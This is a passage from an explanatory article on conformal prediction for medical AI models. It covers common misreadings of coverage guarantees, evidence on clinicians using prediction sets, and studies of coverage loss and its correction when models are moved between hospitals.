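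For a collection of groups, coverage in group G is at least 90% and exceeds 90% by at most (number of groups) / ((n+1) · P(G)). With five groups, 999 patients and a group that makes up 10% of them, the excess is at most 5 percentage points. With 20 groups, the formula gives 20 points, which adds no limit because coverage can't exceed 100% anyway. A randomised version gives exactly 90% coverage, but it may give two identical patients different prediction sets.

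Lee and Ren instead limit the overall size of the miss rate as it varies between patients. One version averages the miss rate over similar patients, then bounds the root mean square of those averages. If a tenth of patients had a 50% miss rate and the rest had none, the ordinary average would be 5%, but the root mean square would be about 16%, which would exceed a 10% limit.

### How medical papers misread the guarantee

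*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) collects misreadings of conformal prediction from papers on its medical uses. The first is that it provides guarantees for individuals. Hullman's example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that calls conformal prediction a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty". The prediction set depends on the patient's own data, but the 90% coverage is an average over patients.

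The error persists in recent papers. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, state the marginal guarantee correctly for skin lesions, then add that the method provides an uncertainty bound for each individual, useful for personalised medicine. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set containing diseases B and D as meaning that the patient has one or the other "with 95% probability". This reading fails for empty sets, which have zero probability of containing the outcome. Six of the 99 calibration patients in the earlier example had empty sets at the 90% threshold. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, compare the mistake to the common belief that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the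 true value.

Some papers also treat the nonconformity score as a detector of unusual patients. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. Three models trained to sort cervical smear images into four categories were given images of bone marrow, and the prediction sets grew for only one of them. A score derived from a model's probabilities is low whenever the model is confident, even if the image is unlike any it was trained on.

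Hullman also criticises sceptics for dismissing the whole approach because its simplest version provides only marginal coverage. Setting separate thresholds for each group or outcome improves on that version, provided the hospital knows which groups matter and has enough patients in them.

### Do the other labels in the set mean anything?

The coverage guarantee concerns only the true label. It doesn't ensure that both labels in "low-grade or high-grade lesion" are plausible, although a doctor who sees that set will naturally assume they are. To check plausibility, Hagos and colleagues asked four experts to label each of 438 test images from smears taken in rural Kenya. The prediction sets exactly matched the experts' set of labels on only about a third of the images. With one model and a 95% target, the sets covered the experts' majority label 96% of the time, but they averaged two of the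 four possible labels and matched the experts' set on 29% of images.

An exact match is a strict test, since the experts agreed only moderately with each other and four other experts might have produced different sets of labels. By another measure in the study, the size of the prediction sets reflected the experts' disagreement for 58% to 93% of images, depending on the model and method. More worryingly, sets built with the simplest score covered only 81% to 86% of majority labels when the target was 90%. Exchangeability is doubtful here because the calibration and test images came from different slides, and high-grade lesions made up 4% of the calibration images but 9% of the test images.

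For written reports, even the definition of a correct answer is disputed. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) studied sets of AI-written X-ray reports, each meant to include at least one acceptable report. Earlier work had judged acceptability with an automatic program that compares a report's findings with those in the original radiologist's report. Across 97 X-ray studies, the program's scores had no positive association with radiologists' judgements of the AI reports. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. When Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated on radiologists' judgements instead, one method reached its 70% target, but its sets averaged 8.6 of the ten available reports.

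### Do clinicians decide better with prediction sets?

Prediction sets can be useful without individual guarantees. A set with several outcomes can flag a case for review, and it may include the right outcome when the model's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), on cancer data, measures the second benefit by the "rescue rate", the share of misclassified samples whose prediction set still contains the true class. The coverage guarantee sets a minimum for this rate. If a model is right 70% of the time and its sets reach 90% coverage, they must contain the true class for at least two thirds of its errors. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, on lung cancer, sensibly suggests responding to an ambiguous set by monitoring the patient more closely or ordering more tests, while leaving the treatment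 unchanged for now.

Hullman and colleagues are less sure how a doctor should use a set, because it doesn't show which member is more likely. Some people form their own judgement and check whether the set contains it, while others consider only the options in the set. With two outcomes, the set also contains less information than the predicted risk. Under the outcome thresholds above, patients with predicted risks of 5% and 11% both get the set "survives or dies", although a doctor who acts at a risk of 10% would treat them differently.

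Conformal sets have nevertheless improved people's accuracy in experiments. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial on non-medical tasks, in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size, though not always faster. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) found that conformal sets made cardiologists more accurate at reading heart tracings. The gain was about half a standard deviation in complex cases and about two thirds of a standard deviation among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. This is the most direct clinical evidence for the method, but the study measured diagnostic accuracy, and better diagnoses do not always improve patients' outcomes.

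Flagging doubtful cases may also change how doctors judge them. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure to diagnose and treat. On conditions where the AI was nearly always wrong, clinicians' diagnoses were 66% accurate without AI and 56% accurate when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician brought accuracy back up to 64%. But clinicians who saw this message missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more needed treatments than clinicians who had no AI.

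The researchers chose by hand which predictions to hide rather than using conformal sets, so a real system would probably hide the wrong ones more often. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. If they read the conformal set "survives or dies" the same way, the patients marked for extra attention could get less treatment.

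## Does it hold when the model moves to another hospital?

Several research teams have calibrated a model on patients from one place and measured its coverage on patients from another. The target was 90%, but coverage on the new patients ranged from 21% to 91%.

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested the situation closest to that of hospitals A and B. They used eICU, a database of intensive care records from 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For each pair of hospitals, they trained and calibrated a model at one and applied it at the other. Coverage was below 90% in 63% of the evaluations for predicting death, 60% for remaining length of stay, and 78% for identifying which of eight conditions a patient had.

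In those figures, a shortfall of one percentage point counts as a failure. Chance alone can produce a shortfall that small, so the worst cases are more informative. For death and length of stay, coverage fell as much as 30 percentage points below the target, so a hospital expecting 90% coverage could get about 60%.

### Calibrating on many hospitals

You and colleagues used the same database but trained and calibrated on many hospitals together, with 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. They split the hospitals in ten ways, each time using about 60% for training, 10% to help choose patient groups, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared logistic regression, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With a 90% target, average coverage across all test patients was between 89.5% and 89.8%.

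This result is much better than those from transfers between single hospitals. A calibration sample of more than 10,000 patients from about eight hospitals depends less on any one hospital's practices. But the test pooled patients from about 16 hospitals, which can hide shortfalls at some of them.

The main experiment shows how much pooled results can differ from results within hospitals. You et al. divided patients by whether the record contained a particular measurement, either urine output or bicarbonate, and gave each group its own threshold. They defined the gap as the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90%. Across all test patients, separate thresholds reduced the gap by 1.9 points for logistic regression, 1.2 for the neural network and 0.3 for XGBoost. When the gap was calculated within each hospital and averaged over 76 hospitals, the reductions were only 0.45 points for logistic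 regression and 0.04 for the neural network, and XGBoost's gap grew by 0.23 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three within-hospital changes was distinguishable from zero.

For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the improvement disappeared because errors at different hospitals had cancelled out. You and colleagues illustrate this with two invented hospitals of equal size. At one, coverage is 80% for patients who have the measurement and 100% for those who lack it. At the other, these figures are reversed. Overall coverage is exactly 90% in each group, yet both hospitals are 10 points off target in both groups. This can happen even if the calibration and test populations are identical.

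XGBoost's result reversed for another reason, the weight each hospital receives. A pooled figure for patients without a urine measurement depends mostly on hospitals where that measurement is often missing. Let e be a hospital's coverage error in a group, p the group's share of that hospital's patients, and p̄ its share of all patients. Then

pooled error = average error + Cov(p/p̄, e),

where the average and the covariance weight each hospital by its total number of patients. Suppose two equally large hospitals lack the measurement for 80% and 20% of their patients, and coverage in this group is 90% at the first and 70% at the second. The average error is −10 points, but the pooled error is only −4, because most of the group is at the hospital where coverage is on target.

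The remaining shortfalls in coverage were larger than these improvements. You and colleagues also checked groups defined by every other eligible measurement. With XGBoost and separate thresholds, the worst-covered group across all test patients was 12 points below target. When they found the worst group within each hospital, the shortfall averaged 19 points, although small groups and chance inflate this figure.

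### Most deaths missed at 89.5% coverage

The same XGBoost model had 89.5% coverage overall, but it covered 97.0% of survivors and only 16.1% of the patients who died. Marginal coverage allows this gap even at the original hospital, so the move may not have caused it. If mortality is μ and overall coverage is at least 1−α, the guarantee ensures only that coverage among deaths is at least 1 − α/μ. Mortality in the ten test samples ranged from 8.1% to 10.9%. At 10.9%, a 90% guarantee ensures that the prediction sets cover about 8% of deaths, and at 10% or below it does not ensure that any are covered.

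Logistic regression covered 88.5% of deaths, although its AUROC was almost the same as XGBoost's (0.879 compared with 0.884). You et al. had trained it to give deaths extra weight, which raises the predicted risks. To test the effect of the probability scale, they multiplied XGBoost's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated. Coverage among deaths rose to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by four reduced it to 2.4%. The AUROC did not change, and overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, so a hospital that monitored only those two numbers would have noticed no difference.

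Setting separate thresholds for survival and death raised XGBoost's coverage among deaths to 90.3%, with 24.6% of patients receiving both labels. The prediction sets still missed every death among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk, so You et al. set a threshold for each combination of outcome and risk third. This covered 90.8% of deaths overall and 91.6% in the lowest third, but gave both labels to 63.7% of patients.

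Only about 2% of the deaths were in the lowest third, so much of that extra ambiguity protects a small number of people, whose deaths a doctor would least expect. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on what staff could do for the nearly two thirds of a unit's patients whom the model would mark as uncertain.

### Should patients or hospitals count equally?

A limit that holds on average can also be exceeded at individual hospitals that supplied the calibration data. *When Average Calibration Fails* (Shahid, 2026) used conformal risk control to limit the average share of tumour missed to 10% on brain scans from 1,251 patients. Shahid excluded hospitals with fewer than six patients, then calibrated on half of each remaining hospital's patients and tested on the other half, repeating this for three random splits.

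With one threshold for everybody, an average of 8 of the 20 hospitals exceeded the 10% limit, and the worst missed 17.8% of the tumour. Some small hospitals may have exceeded it by chance, as a few had only about three test patients. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15.0% miss rate at one of the largest hospitals, which had 382 patients.

Pooling the calibration patients gives every patient equal weight, so large hospitals dominate the average. Suppose the model misses an average of 9% of the tumour at a hospital with 900 patients and 19% at a hospital with 100. The average over patients is 10%, but the average over hospitals is 14%. A health system that promises a 10% average miss rate has to specify which average it means, and neither one limits the miss rate at the second hospital.

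Letting each hospital set its own threshold would target the right quantity, but many hospitals had too few patients. With fewer than the nine calibration scans that a 10% limit requires, the program must mark practically the whole scan as tumour. Shahid compared several compromises:

| How the threshold is set | Hospitals above 10%, of 20 | Worst miss rate | Marked volume relative to true tumour |
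|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from pooled patients | 8.0 | 17.8% | 1.5 times |
| Each hospital's own threshold | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83 times |
| Average of local thresholds, weighted by patients | 8.3 | 18.6% | 1.4 times |
| Average of local thresholds, hospitals equal | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3 times |
| Blend of local and pooled results | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0 times |

Counting hospitals equally is simple, but it works partly because the small hospitals' extreme thresholds pull the shared threshold towards caution, so it might help less in a network with fewer small hospitals. The blend gives a hospital's own data a weight of n/(n+19), where n is its number of calibration scans, so a hospital with 19 scans relies equally on its own results and the pooled ones. Shahid chose 19 after comparing results on these same hospitals, and the blended thresholds have no formal guarantee.

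Shahid also tried minimising the marked volume directly, subject only to the 10% limit on the average. The optimiser reduced the volume by allowing more errors at small, difficult hospitals. About 12 hospitals exceeded 10%, and the worst missed 35% of the tumour.

All 20 hospitals contributed calibration patients, so none was new to the method. The experiment also used a single program, trained on another public collection of brain tumour scans. If that collection overlaps with the one used in the experiment, miss rates on unfamiliar scans could be higher.

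### A sepsis model that nearly kept its guarantee

In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained and calibrated a model on sepsis patients in Boston. They set separate thresholds for survival and death, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. The prediction sets missed the true outcome for 10.5% of 4,187 other Boston patients and 11.8% of 10,362 eICU patients. Among patients who died, the error rate rose from 11.1% in Boston to 12.7% in eICU. The AUROC fell more noticeably, from 0.858 to 0.800.

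The error rate stayed low partly because more patients received both labels, a prediction that cannot be wrong. This happened for 38.6% of patients in eICU, compared with 29.4% in Boston. Among patients who received a single label, the error rate rose from about 15% to 19%. In Boston, 3.5% of the patients labelled only "survives" died, compared with 5.0% in eICU. A doctor who took that label as reassurance would therefore be wrong about 40% more often after the move, even though overall coverage fell by just over one percentage point.

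Two-label sets also explain why Yang and colleagues report errors for 43.8% of eICU patients without conformal prediction but 11.8% with it. They chose the ordinary model's cutoff so that both versions missed the same number of deaths. The ordinary model wrongly predicted death for 3,319 more survivors than the conformal version, which gave both labels to 3,323 survivors. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from replacing a wrong answer with no answer. That may still be useful because it avoids thousands of false alarms, but somebody has to assess those patients.

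The proof of the method's validity assumes exchangeability, so it does not cover a move to another hospital, although Yang and colleagues describe the proven validity as important for use across hospitals. They also used the calibration patients to tune the model, which breaks the separation between training and calibration that the proof requires. With a 99.9% target, which permits an error rate of 0.1%, the error rate in Boston itself was 1.1%, though tuning may not be the only cause.

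Another sepsis study shows that coverage can hold in a new cohort even when the model has little predictive value. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) used gene activity in blood to predict death among 936 patients in four cohorts, testing on each cohort in turn after training and calibrating on the other three. With 7,660 individual genes as inputs, logistic regression averaged 56% coverage against a 90% target. With the same genes summarised as 50 scores for biological processes, it averaged 91%.

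The AUROC was about 0.55 for both models, barely better than chance. The model with thousands of inputs was far more overconfident in the new cohorts, so its prediction sets excluded the true outcome more often. The other model probably reached 91% coverage by giving many patients both labels. One test cohort had only 35 patients, so the exact averages are uncertain, but a 35-point difference in coverage is large for two models with the same data and almost the same AUROC.

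### Larger failures in pancreatic cancer and kidney disease

A model can also lose coverage while still ranking patients well. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), Yasar, Yagin and colleagues trained a model to sort pancreatic tumours into two subtypes that tend to respond differently to chemotherapy. When they moved it from a research cohort of 140 tumours to another of 150, the AUROC fell only from 0.959 to 0.938, but four conformal methods covered 78% to 85% of tumours against a 95% target.

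A small calibration sample explains part of this. The rarer subtype had only nine calibration tumours, fewer than the 19 that a 95% guarantee requires, so its coverage would average at most 90% even without any shift. Yasar and colleagues therefore enlarged the original cohort's calibration sample to include 30 tumours of the rarer subtype. Coverage then reached 93% at the 95% target, but it was 82% at a 90% target and 77% at an 80% target. The larger sample therefore did not solve the problem. Calibrating on 37 tumours from the new cohort restored coverage, though at the 95% target about 61% of cases needed referral to an expert.

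The labels may have shifted between cohorts, because Yasar and colleagues assigned each tumour to a subtype by comparing its gene activity with the average in its own cohort. The same tumour could receive different labels in different cohorts. A separate classifier that doesn't depend on the cohort average agreed with only 71% of the labels in the new cohort, so some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about borderline tumours.

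The largest failure followed a much more extreme shift. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on data from a hospital in Vellore, India, and tested them on 97 patients from Boston. The target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage was 80% to 98% on the Vellore test patients and 21% to 25% in Boston. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58.

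In Vellore 62.5% of the patients had kidney disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were absent from the Boston records, and Eniolade filled them in with typical Vellore values. The definition of the disease may also have differed, because Eniolade identified it in Boston from kidney function during a single admission, and a temporary illness can also reduce kidney function. With logistic regression, every Boston patient's prediction set contained a single label, and coverage was 23.7%. That equals the share of patients with the disease, as would happen if the model labelled everyone as having it. Eniolade calls the experiment a stress test and says that it does not estimate performance in real clinical use, but it does show that coverage can collapse even when every prediction set contains a single label.

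### What separates small failures from large ones

Coverage depends on only one feature of the data, the distribution of the scores that patients' true outcomes receive. You and colleagues use this to bound the damage from a shift. If no scores are tied, expected coverage at the new hospital differs from the target by at most

δ + 1/(n+1),

where n is the number of calibration patients. To find δ, one compares the share of patients whose true outcome scores at or below a given value at the two hospitals, and takes the largest difference over all values. With thousands of calibration patients the second term is negligible, so a large failure requires a large δ. In practice, this means that the model has become confidently wrong about many more patients.

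Differences in patient characteristics are a poor guide to δ. In the sepsis study, 93 of the 103 inputs differed significantly between Boston and eICU, and 54% of patients in Boston were on drugs to raise blood pressure, compared with 32% in eICU, yet coverage fell by only 1.3 points. In the pancreatic study, a classifier given the genes that define the subtypes could hardly distinguish tumours by cohort (AUROC 0.58), yet coverage was at least 10 points below target. The fall in the prediction model's AUROC is no better a guide, since it was larger in the sepsis study.

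The sepsis model had some advantages over the others. Mortality was similar in both places, 16.5% and 17.0%, and death in hospital needs less interpretation than a tumour subtype. It also had more than 3,000 calibration patients. For the kidney models, disease frequency changed, inputs were missing and the definition of the disease may have differed. These differences plausibly explain why the sepsis model's failure was small and the kidney models' failure was very large, but the studies cannot separate their effects because several things changed together in each.

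A hospital also cannot rely on larger prediction sets as a warning. Larger sets became more common when the sepsis model moved, but the kidney models' sets did not grow. Measuring δ or coverage directly requires patients' outcomes. These studies all had outcomes because they used old records, but a hospital adopting a model would have to wait for them or use a correction that relies on further assumptions.

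The studies are also not fully independent, because Tuwani and Beam, You and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used eICU, whose records are more than a decade old. Yang and colleagues excluded patients who left intensive care within 24 hours or were missing more than 30% of their data, so their coverage figures do not apply to such patients. Doctors did not use the predictions to treat patients in any of the studies, so we cannot tell from the results whether coverage would last once doctors acted on the model's predictions.

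## Can a guarantee be carried to a new hospital without outcomes from its patients?

When hospital B installs hospital A's model, it has its own patients' ages, diagnoses and blood tests, but it will not know their outcomes for some time. Several methods adjust A's threshold in the meantime. Each replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption about how the two hospitals differ.

### Reweighting patients by their characteristics

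The best-known correction assumes covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of each outcome at both hospitals. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration patient by the density ratio w(x), which is the frequency of patients with characteristics x at hospital B divided by their frequency at hospital A.

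Suppose the hospitals differ only in their share of patients over 80, which is 20% at A and 40% at B. Patients over 80 then have a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and younger patients have a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. For a new patient with characteristics x, calibration patient i holds a share of the total weight equal to

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The new patient has the remaining share of the weight, w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats that patient's score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which patients with scores at or below it have at least 90% of the weight.

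If 20 of the 99 calibration patients are over 80, the weights of all 99 add up to 99.25, or 101.25 with a new patient over 80. Patients above the threshold may account for at most a tenth of that total, about 10.1, and the new patient's weight of 2 counts toward this limit. The remaining 8.1 allows the method to miss four calibration patients over 80 or ten younger ones, whereas the unweighted method may miss nine of any age. The threshold therefore rises if the model makes larger errors on older patients.

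The proof differs from the ranking argument in one step. Given the 100 records in shuffled order, the probability that a record is the new patient's is proportional to its weight instead of equal for all records, so a record from someone over 80 is 2.7 times as likely to be the new patient's as a record from someone younger. With the correct weights, coverage at B is at least 90%.

In this example, B only has to report its share of patients over 80. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a hospital protects privacy by sharing only the overall frequency of a sensitive attribute, not each patient's value. Usually the hospitals differ in many characteristics, and a statistician estimates the weights by training a classifier to predict a patient's hospital from their record. If the classifier gives a probability p that the patient is from B, the weight is p/(1−p), up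 to a constant that cancels out.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, which reduced average coverage to 82%. Using estimated weights raised it to 91%. Because they created the shift this way, the method's main assumption was certain to hold.

### Different treatment and different patients

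The assumption fails whenever differences in treatment between hospitals change the outcomes of patients with the same recorded data. Suppose B admits the same mix of patients as A but has no specialist on duty at night, and its patients with sepsis die twice as often as A's. Because the patient mix is the same, every weight is 1 and the method leaves A's threshold unchanged.

The method can also fail when the hospitals' patients barely overlap. Suppose 20 of A's 999 calibration patients resemble those at B and have weights of 40, while the other 979 have weights of 0.2. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

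(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is 31 here. Coverage would then vary between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 999 equally weighted patients. A new patient whose own weight is more than a ninth of the calibration total gets every possible outcome in the set.

*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) bounds the excess miss rate for a single calibration sample. The bound grows roughly in proportion to B/√m, where B is the largest weight and m is the number of calibration patients, so doubling the largest weight takes four times as many patients to offset. The bound is also very loose. With 1,000 patients, a largest weight of 5 and 90% confidence, its first term alone allows an excess of 43 percentage points.

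If A has never treated some kind of patient that B admits, the weight for those patients is infinite and the theorem does not apply. In about 2% of cases in the wing experiment, one type of classifier gave a probability of 1 that a measurement came from the shifted data. Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. This keeps the calculation stable, but it can make the weights wrong for the patients A has the least data on.

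Recording more patient characteristics makes it more plausible that similar patients have similar outcomes at both hospitals, because fewer causes of death are left out. But it also makes the two hospitals' patients easier to tell apart, which makes the weights more extreme.

### Transport between American intensive care units

Tuwani and Beam also tried weighting on the hospital pairs behind their unweighted results in the previous section. They estimated the weights from patients' characteristics alone, using 306 features computed from 20 clinical variables.

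| Prediction | Evaluations below 90% coverage, unweighted | Weighted | Average set size, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 of 2 outcomes | 1.64 |
| Eight conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 of 8 | 6.81 |
| Remaining length of stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Weighting prevented most of the shortfalls, but the sets became much larger. They averaged 1.64 outcomes, so at least 64% of patients got the set "survives or dies". The intervals averaged 34 days wide, which is close to useless when a typical stay in intensive care lasts two or three days, although a few extremely wide intervals may have raised that average.

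Larger sets cover more outcomes whatever the cause of the shift, so the improvement doesn't by itself support Tuwani and Beam's claim that covariate shift caused most of the original failures. A classifier could tell two hospitals' patients apart with an average AUROC of 0.94, so there was little overlap, and the weights were probably extreme enough to enlarge the sets on their own. Comparing the weighted sets with unweighted sets of the same average size would help show whether the improvement came from correcting for covariate shift or just from using larger sets.

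Weighting did help across patient groups. For predicting death, unweighted prediction sets reached the target coverage in one of six ethnic groups, and weighted sets reached it in five. For length of stay, weighting raised coverage within the groups but not to the target.

### Neighbourhood calibration for EEG

Another approach is to calibrate each prediction on its nearest neighbours in the calibration sample, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tested this on EEG recordings of brain activity, which a model sorted into six types of event. With an 80% target, the method covered 87% of recordings when they split the data at random, compared with 53% for standard conformal prediction. The average set grew from 0.90 to 1.22 labels.

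Standard conformal prediction should have achieved about 80% coverage or more, rather than 53%, because a random split makes the calibration and test recordings exchangeable. A 27-point shortfall in a large test sample is very unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests a problem in the experiment. The 34-point improvement is therefore weak evidence for the neighbourhood method.

The study doesn't test a move between hospitals, but every method fell well short of 80% even on recordings from new patients in the same hospital's collection. Density-ratio weights did no better than standard conformal prediction in either split, which Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating densities from so many EEG features.

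### Reweighting patients by their outcomes

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, assume instead that patients with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals. A patient's weight is then the frequency of their outcome at B divided by its frequency at A. If 5% of patients die at A and 10% at B, patients who died have a weight of 2 and survivors have a weight of about 0.95. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, except that "survives" and "dies" each get their own threshold because the new patient's outcome is unknown.

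These weights are much easier to estimate because there are only two. B may already know its overall death rate. If not, it can estimate the rate from the model's predictions. Suppose that at A the model flags 60% of the patients who die and 10% of the survivors. If it flags 15% of patients at B, B's death rate μ must satisfy 0.6μ + 0.1(1−μ) = 0.15, so μ is 10%.

This calculation goes wrong if something other than the death rate changes the number of flags. If B records oxygen differently and the model flags 15% of B's survivors, a true death rate of 5% would look like 14.5%. B can partly check for such problems, because under label shift the distribution of predicted risks at B must be a mixture of the distributions for A's survivors and A's patients who died.

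Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that coverage at B is at least 90% if the weights are exactly right. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the samples used to estimate them grow. They tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, where estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than the true weights.

They also show that a hospital can avoid the weights by setting a separate threshold for each outcome, as in the Mondrian method described earlier. Under label shift, patients who die have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals, so 90% coverage among deaths carries over to B. Coverage among survivors carries over for the same reason, so overall coverage is at least 90% whatever the death rate. Unlike the guarantee with estimated weights, this guarantee holds exactly for finite samples.

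Even then, a doctor at B should read the sets differently. In the earlier example with 999 calibration patients, 27% of those whose set contained only "dies" died. If the death rate doubled under label shift, about 44% of such patients would die. The number of patients who died after getting a set containing only "survives" would double.

Label shift is most plausible when a disease causes the recorded symptoms and becomes more or less common, as in an epidemic. It is less plausible for deaths in intensive care. If hospital B has more deaths because it admits patients later in their illness, its survivors will probably look sicker than hospital A's too.

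### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious approach limits the size of the shift without specifying its form. Let a "kind" of patient mean a combination of characteristics and outcome, and suppose that no kind is more than Γ times as common at B as at A. The patients whom A's prediction sets miss are then at most Γ times as common at B, so

P(miss at B) ≤ Γ · P(miss at A) ≤ Γα.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% at hospital B, hospital A calibrates for a miss rate of 10%/Γ. With Γ = 5, that is 2%, which requires at least 1/0.02 − 1 = 49 calibration patients. If errors are normally distributed, intervals with 98% coverage are 41% wider than intervals with 90% coverage.

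The earlier guarantee for every group above a certain size uses the same calculation. If hospital B admitted only one group that makes up a fifth of hospital A's patients, that group would be five times as common at B as at A, so Γ would be 5. But the new rule also covers changes in treatment, as long as they don't make any combination of characteristics and outcome more than Γ times as common.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) generalises this rule. It guarantees coverage for every distribution whose difference from A's, measured by a chosen f-divergence, stays within a set limit. An ordinary threshold with a stricter target again covers the worst case. The Γ rule is the special case in which the divergence is zero if no ratio exceeds Γ and infinite otherwise.

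Other divergences limit the average size of the shift instead of its maximum. Suppose the ratio between the two hospitals' frequencies has a standard deviation of 0.5 across A's patients. Calibrating at about 97.6% then guarantees 90% coverage at B, apart from a small correction for sample size. Coverage falls gradually as the true shift grows beyond the size planned for.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the lost coverage using the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent patients who all come from A, the loss is at most 2d − d². If d is 5 percentage points, this bound allows coverage at B to be up to 9.75 points below target. In this case the loss is also at most d, because the probability that a score falls below the threshold can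 differ by no more than d between A and B. The paper's general bound also applies to dependent patients.

With this bound, A can compensate for a d of 5 points by raising its target from 90% to 95%, but no target is strict enough if d is 10 points or more. The Γ rule also works for much larger differences. With Γ = 5, d can be as high as 80 points, and 98% coverage at A still ensures 90% at B.

Barber and colleagues also allow weights, for example to count recent patients more than earlier ones. The hospital must fix these weights without looking at the data. Coverage then stays at 90% if the patients are exchangeable. Density-ratio weights estimated from data don't guarantee this, even if the two hospitals are identical.

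### Nobody can read Γ off hospital A's records

All the worst-case guarantees depend on a number that cannot be determined from A's data. Two versions of hospital B could have identical patient characteristics but different death rates. In one, patients die as often as similar patients at A, while in the other, patients with a 2% predicted risk die ten times as often. A's records and B's records before any outcomes arrive are the same in both cases, but only the second version requires a Γ of at least 10.

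Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing the allowed shift from the variation within the existing data. Their procedure searches for groups of patients with similar characteristics for whom coverage is poor, and sets the allowed shift large enough to protect them. They call this approach heuristic. It protects B if the difference between the hospitals resembles differences already present among A's patients, which A cannot confirm.

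The failures in the previous section suggest how large Γ can be. In the worst transfers between single American hospitals, about 40% of outcomes were missed instead of 10%, which implies a Γ of at least 4. The kidney disease models missed at least 75% in Boston. If they had missed the permitted 10% in India, Γ would be at least 7.5, so planning for Γ = 5 would have been unsafe. Differences in death rates can explain part of this, since the rates varied by a factor of up to 2.4 within the middle half of the 179 American hospitals mentioned earlier.

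Hospital B could estimate the model's accuracy from the model's own confidence, but the estimate may be off by several percentage points. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. One model rated breast density with 67% accuracy at the institutions that supplied its data and 52% at an outside institution. After the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities, the best method's estimate of the outside accuracy was off by 8 percentage points and the others by 10 to 17. For a model that detects cancer spread in tissue images, accuracy fell from 99% to 85% at a new hospital, and the best estimate was off by 4 points.

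The rescaling needs access to a model's internals, which commercial products may not provide. Without the rescaling, the smallest errors were about 20 and 9 points. Without outcomes, B also couldn't tell which method was best. Estimates like these might justify a closer look at a model, but they are too rough to support a 90% guarantee.

### Combining several known hospitals

With data from several hospitals, one can instead assume that a new site is a mixture of known populations in unknown proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. They train a classifier to estimate which population each new case comes from, and give more weight to calibration cases from the more likely populations. The guarantee requires the classifier's estimates to be right on average at the new site. They tested the method on images and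 language models, not patients.

If B is such a mixture, a simpler method works without the classifier. Each known hospital calculates its own threshold, and B uses the highest. Coverage is then at least 90% for patients from each population, and therefore for any mixture of them. The drawback is that the most difficult hospital determines the size of everyone's sets. This method still fails if B treats patients in a way that none of the others do.

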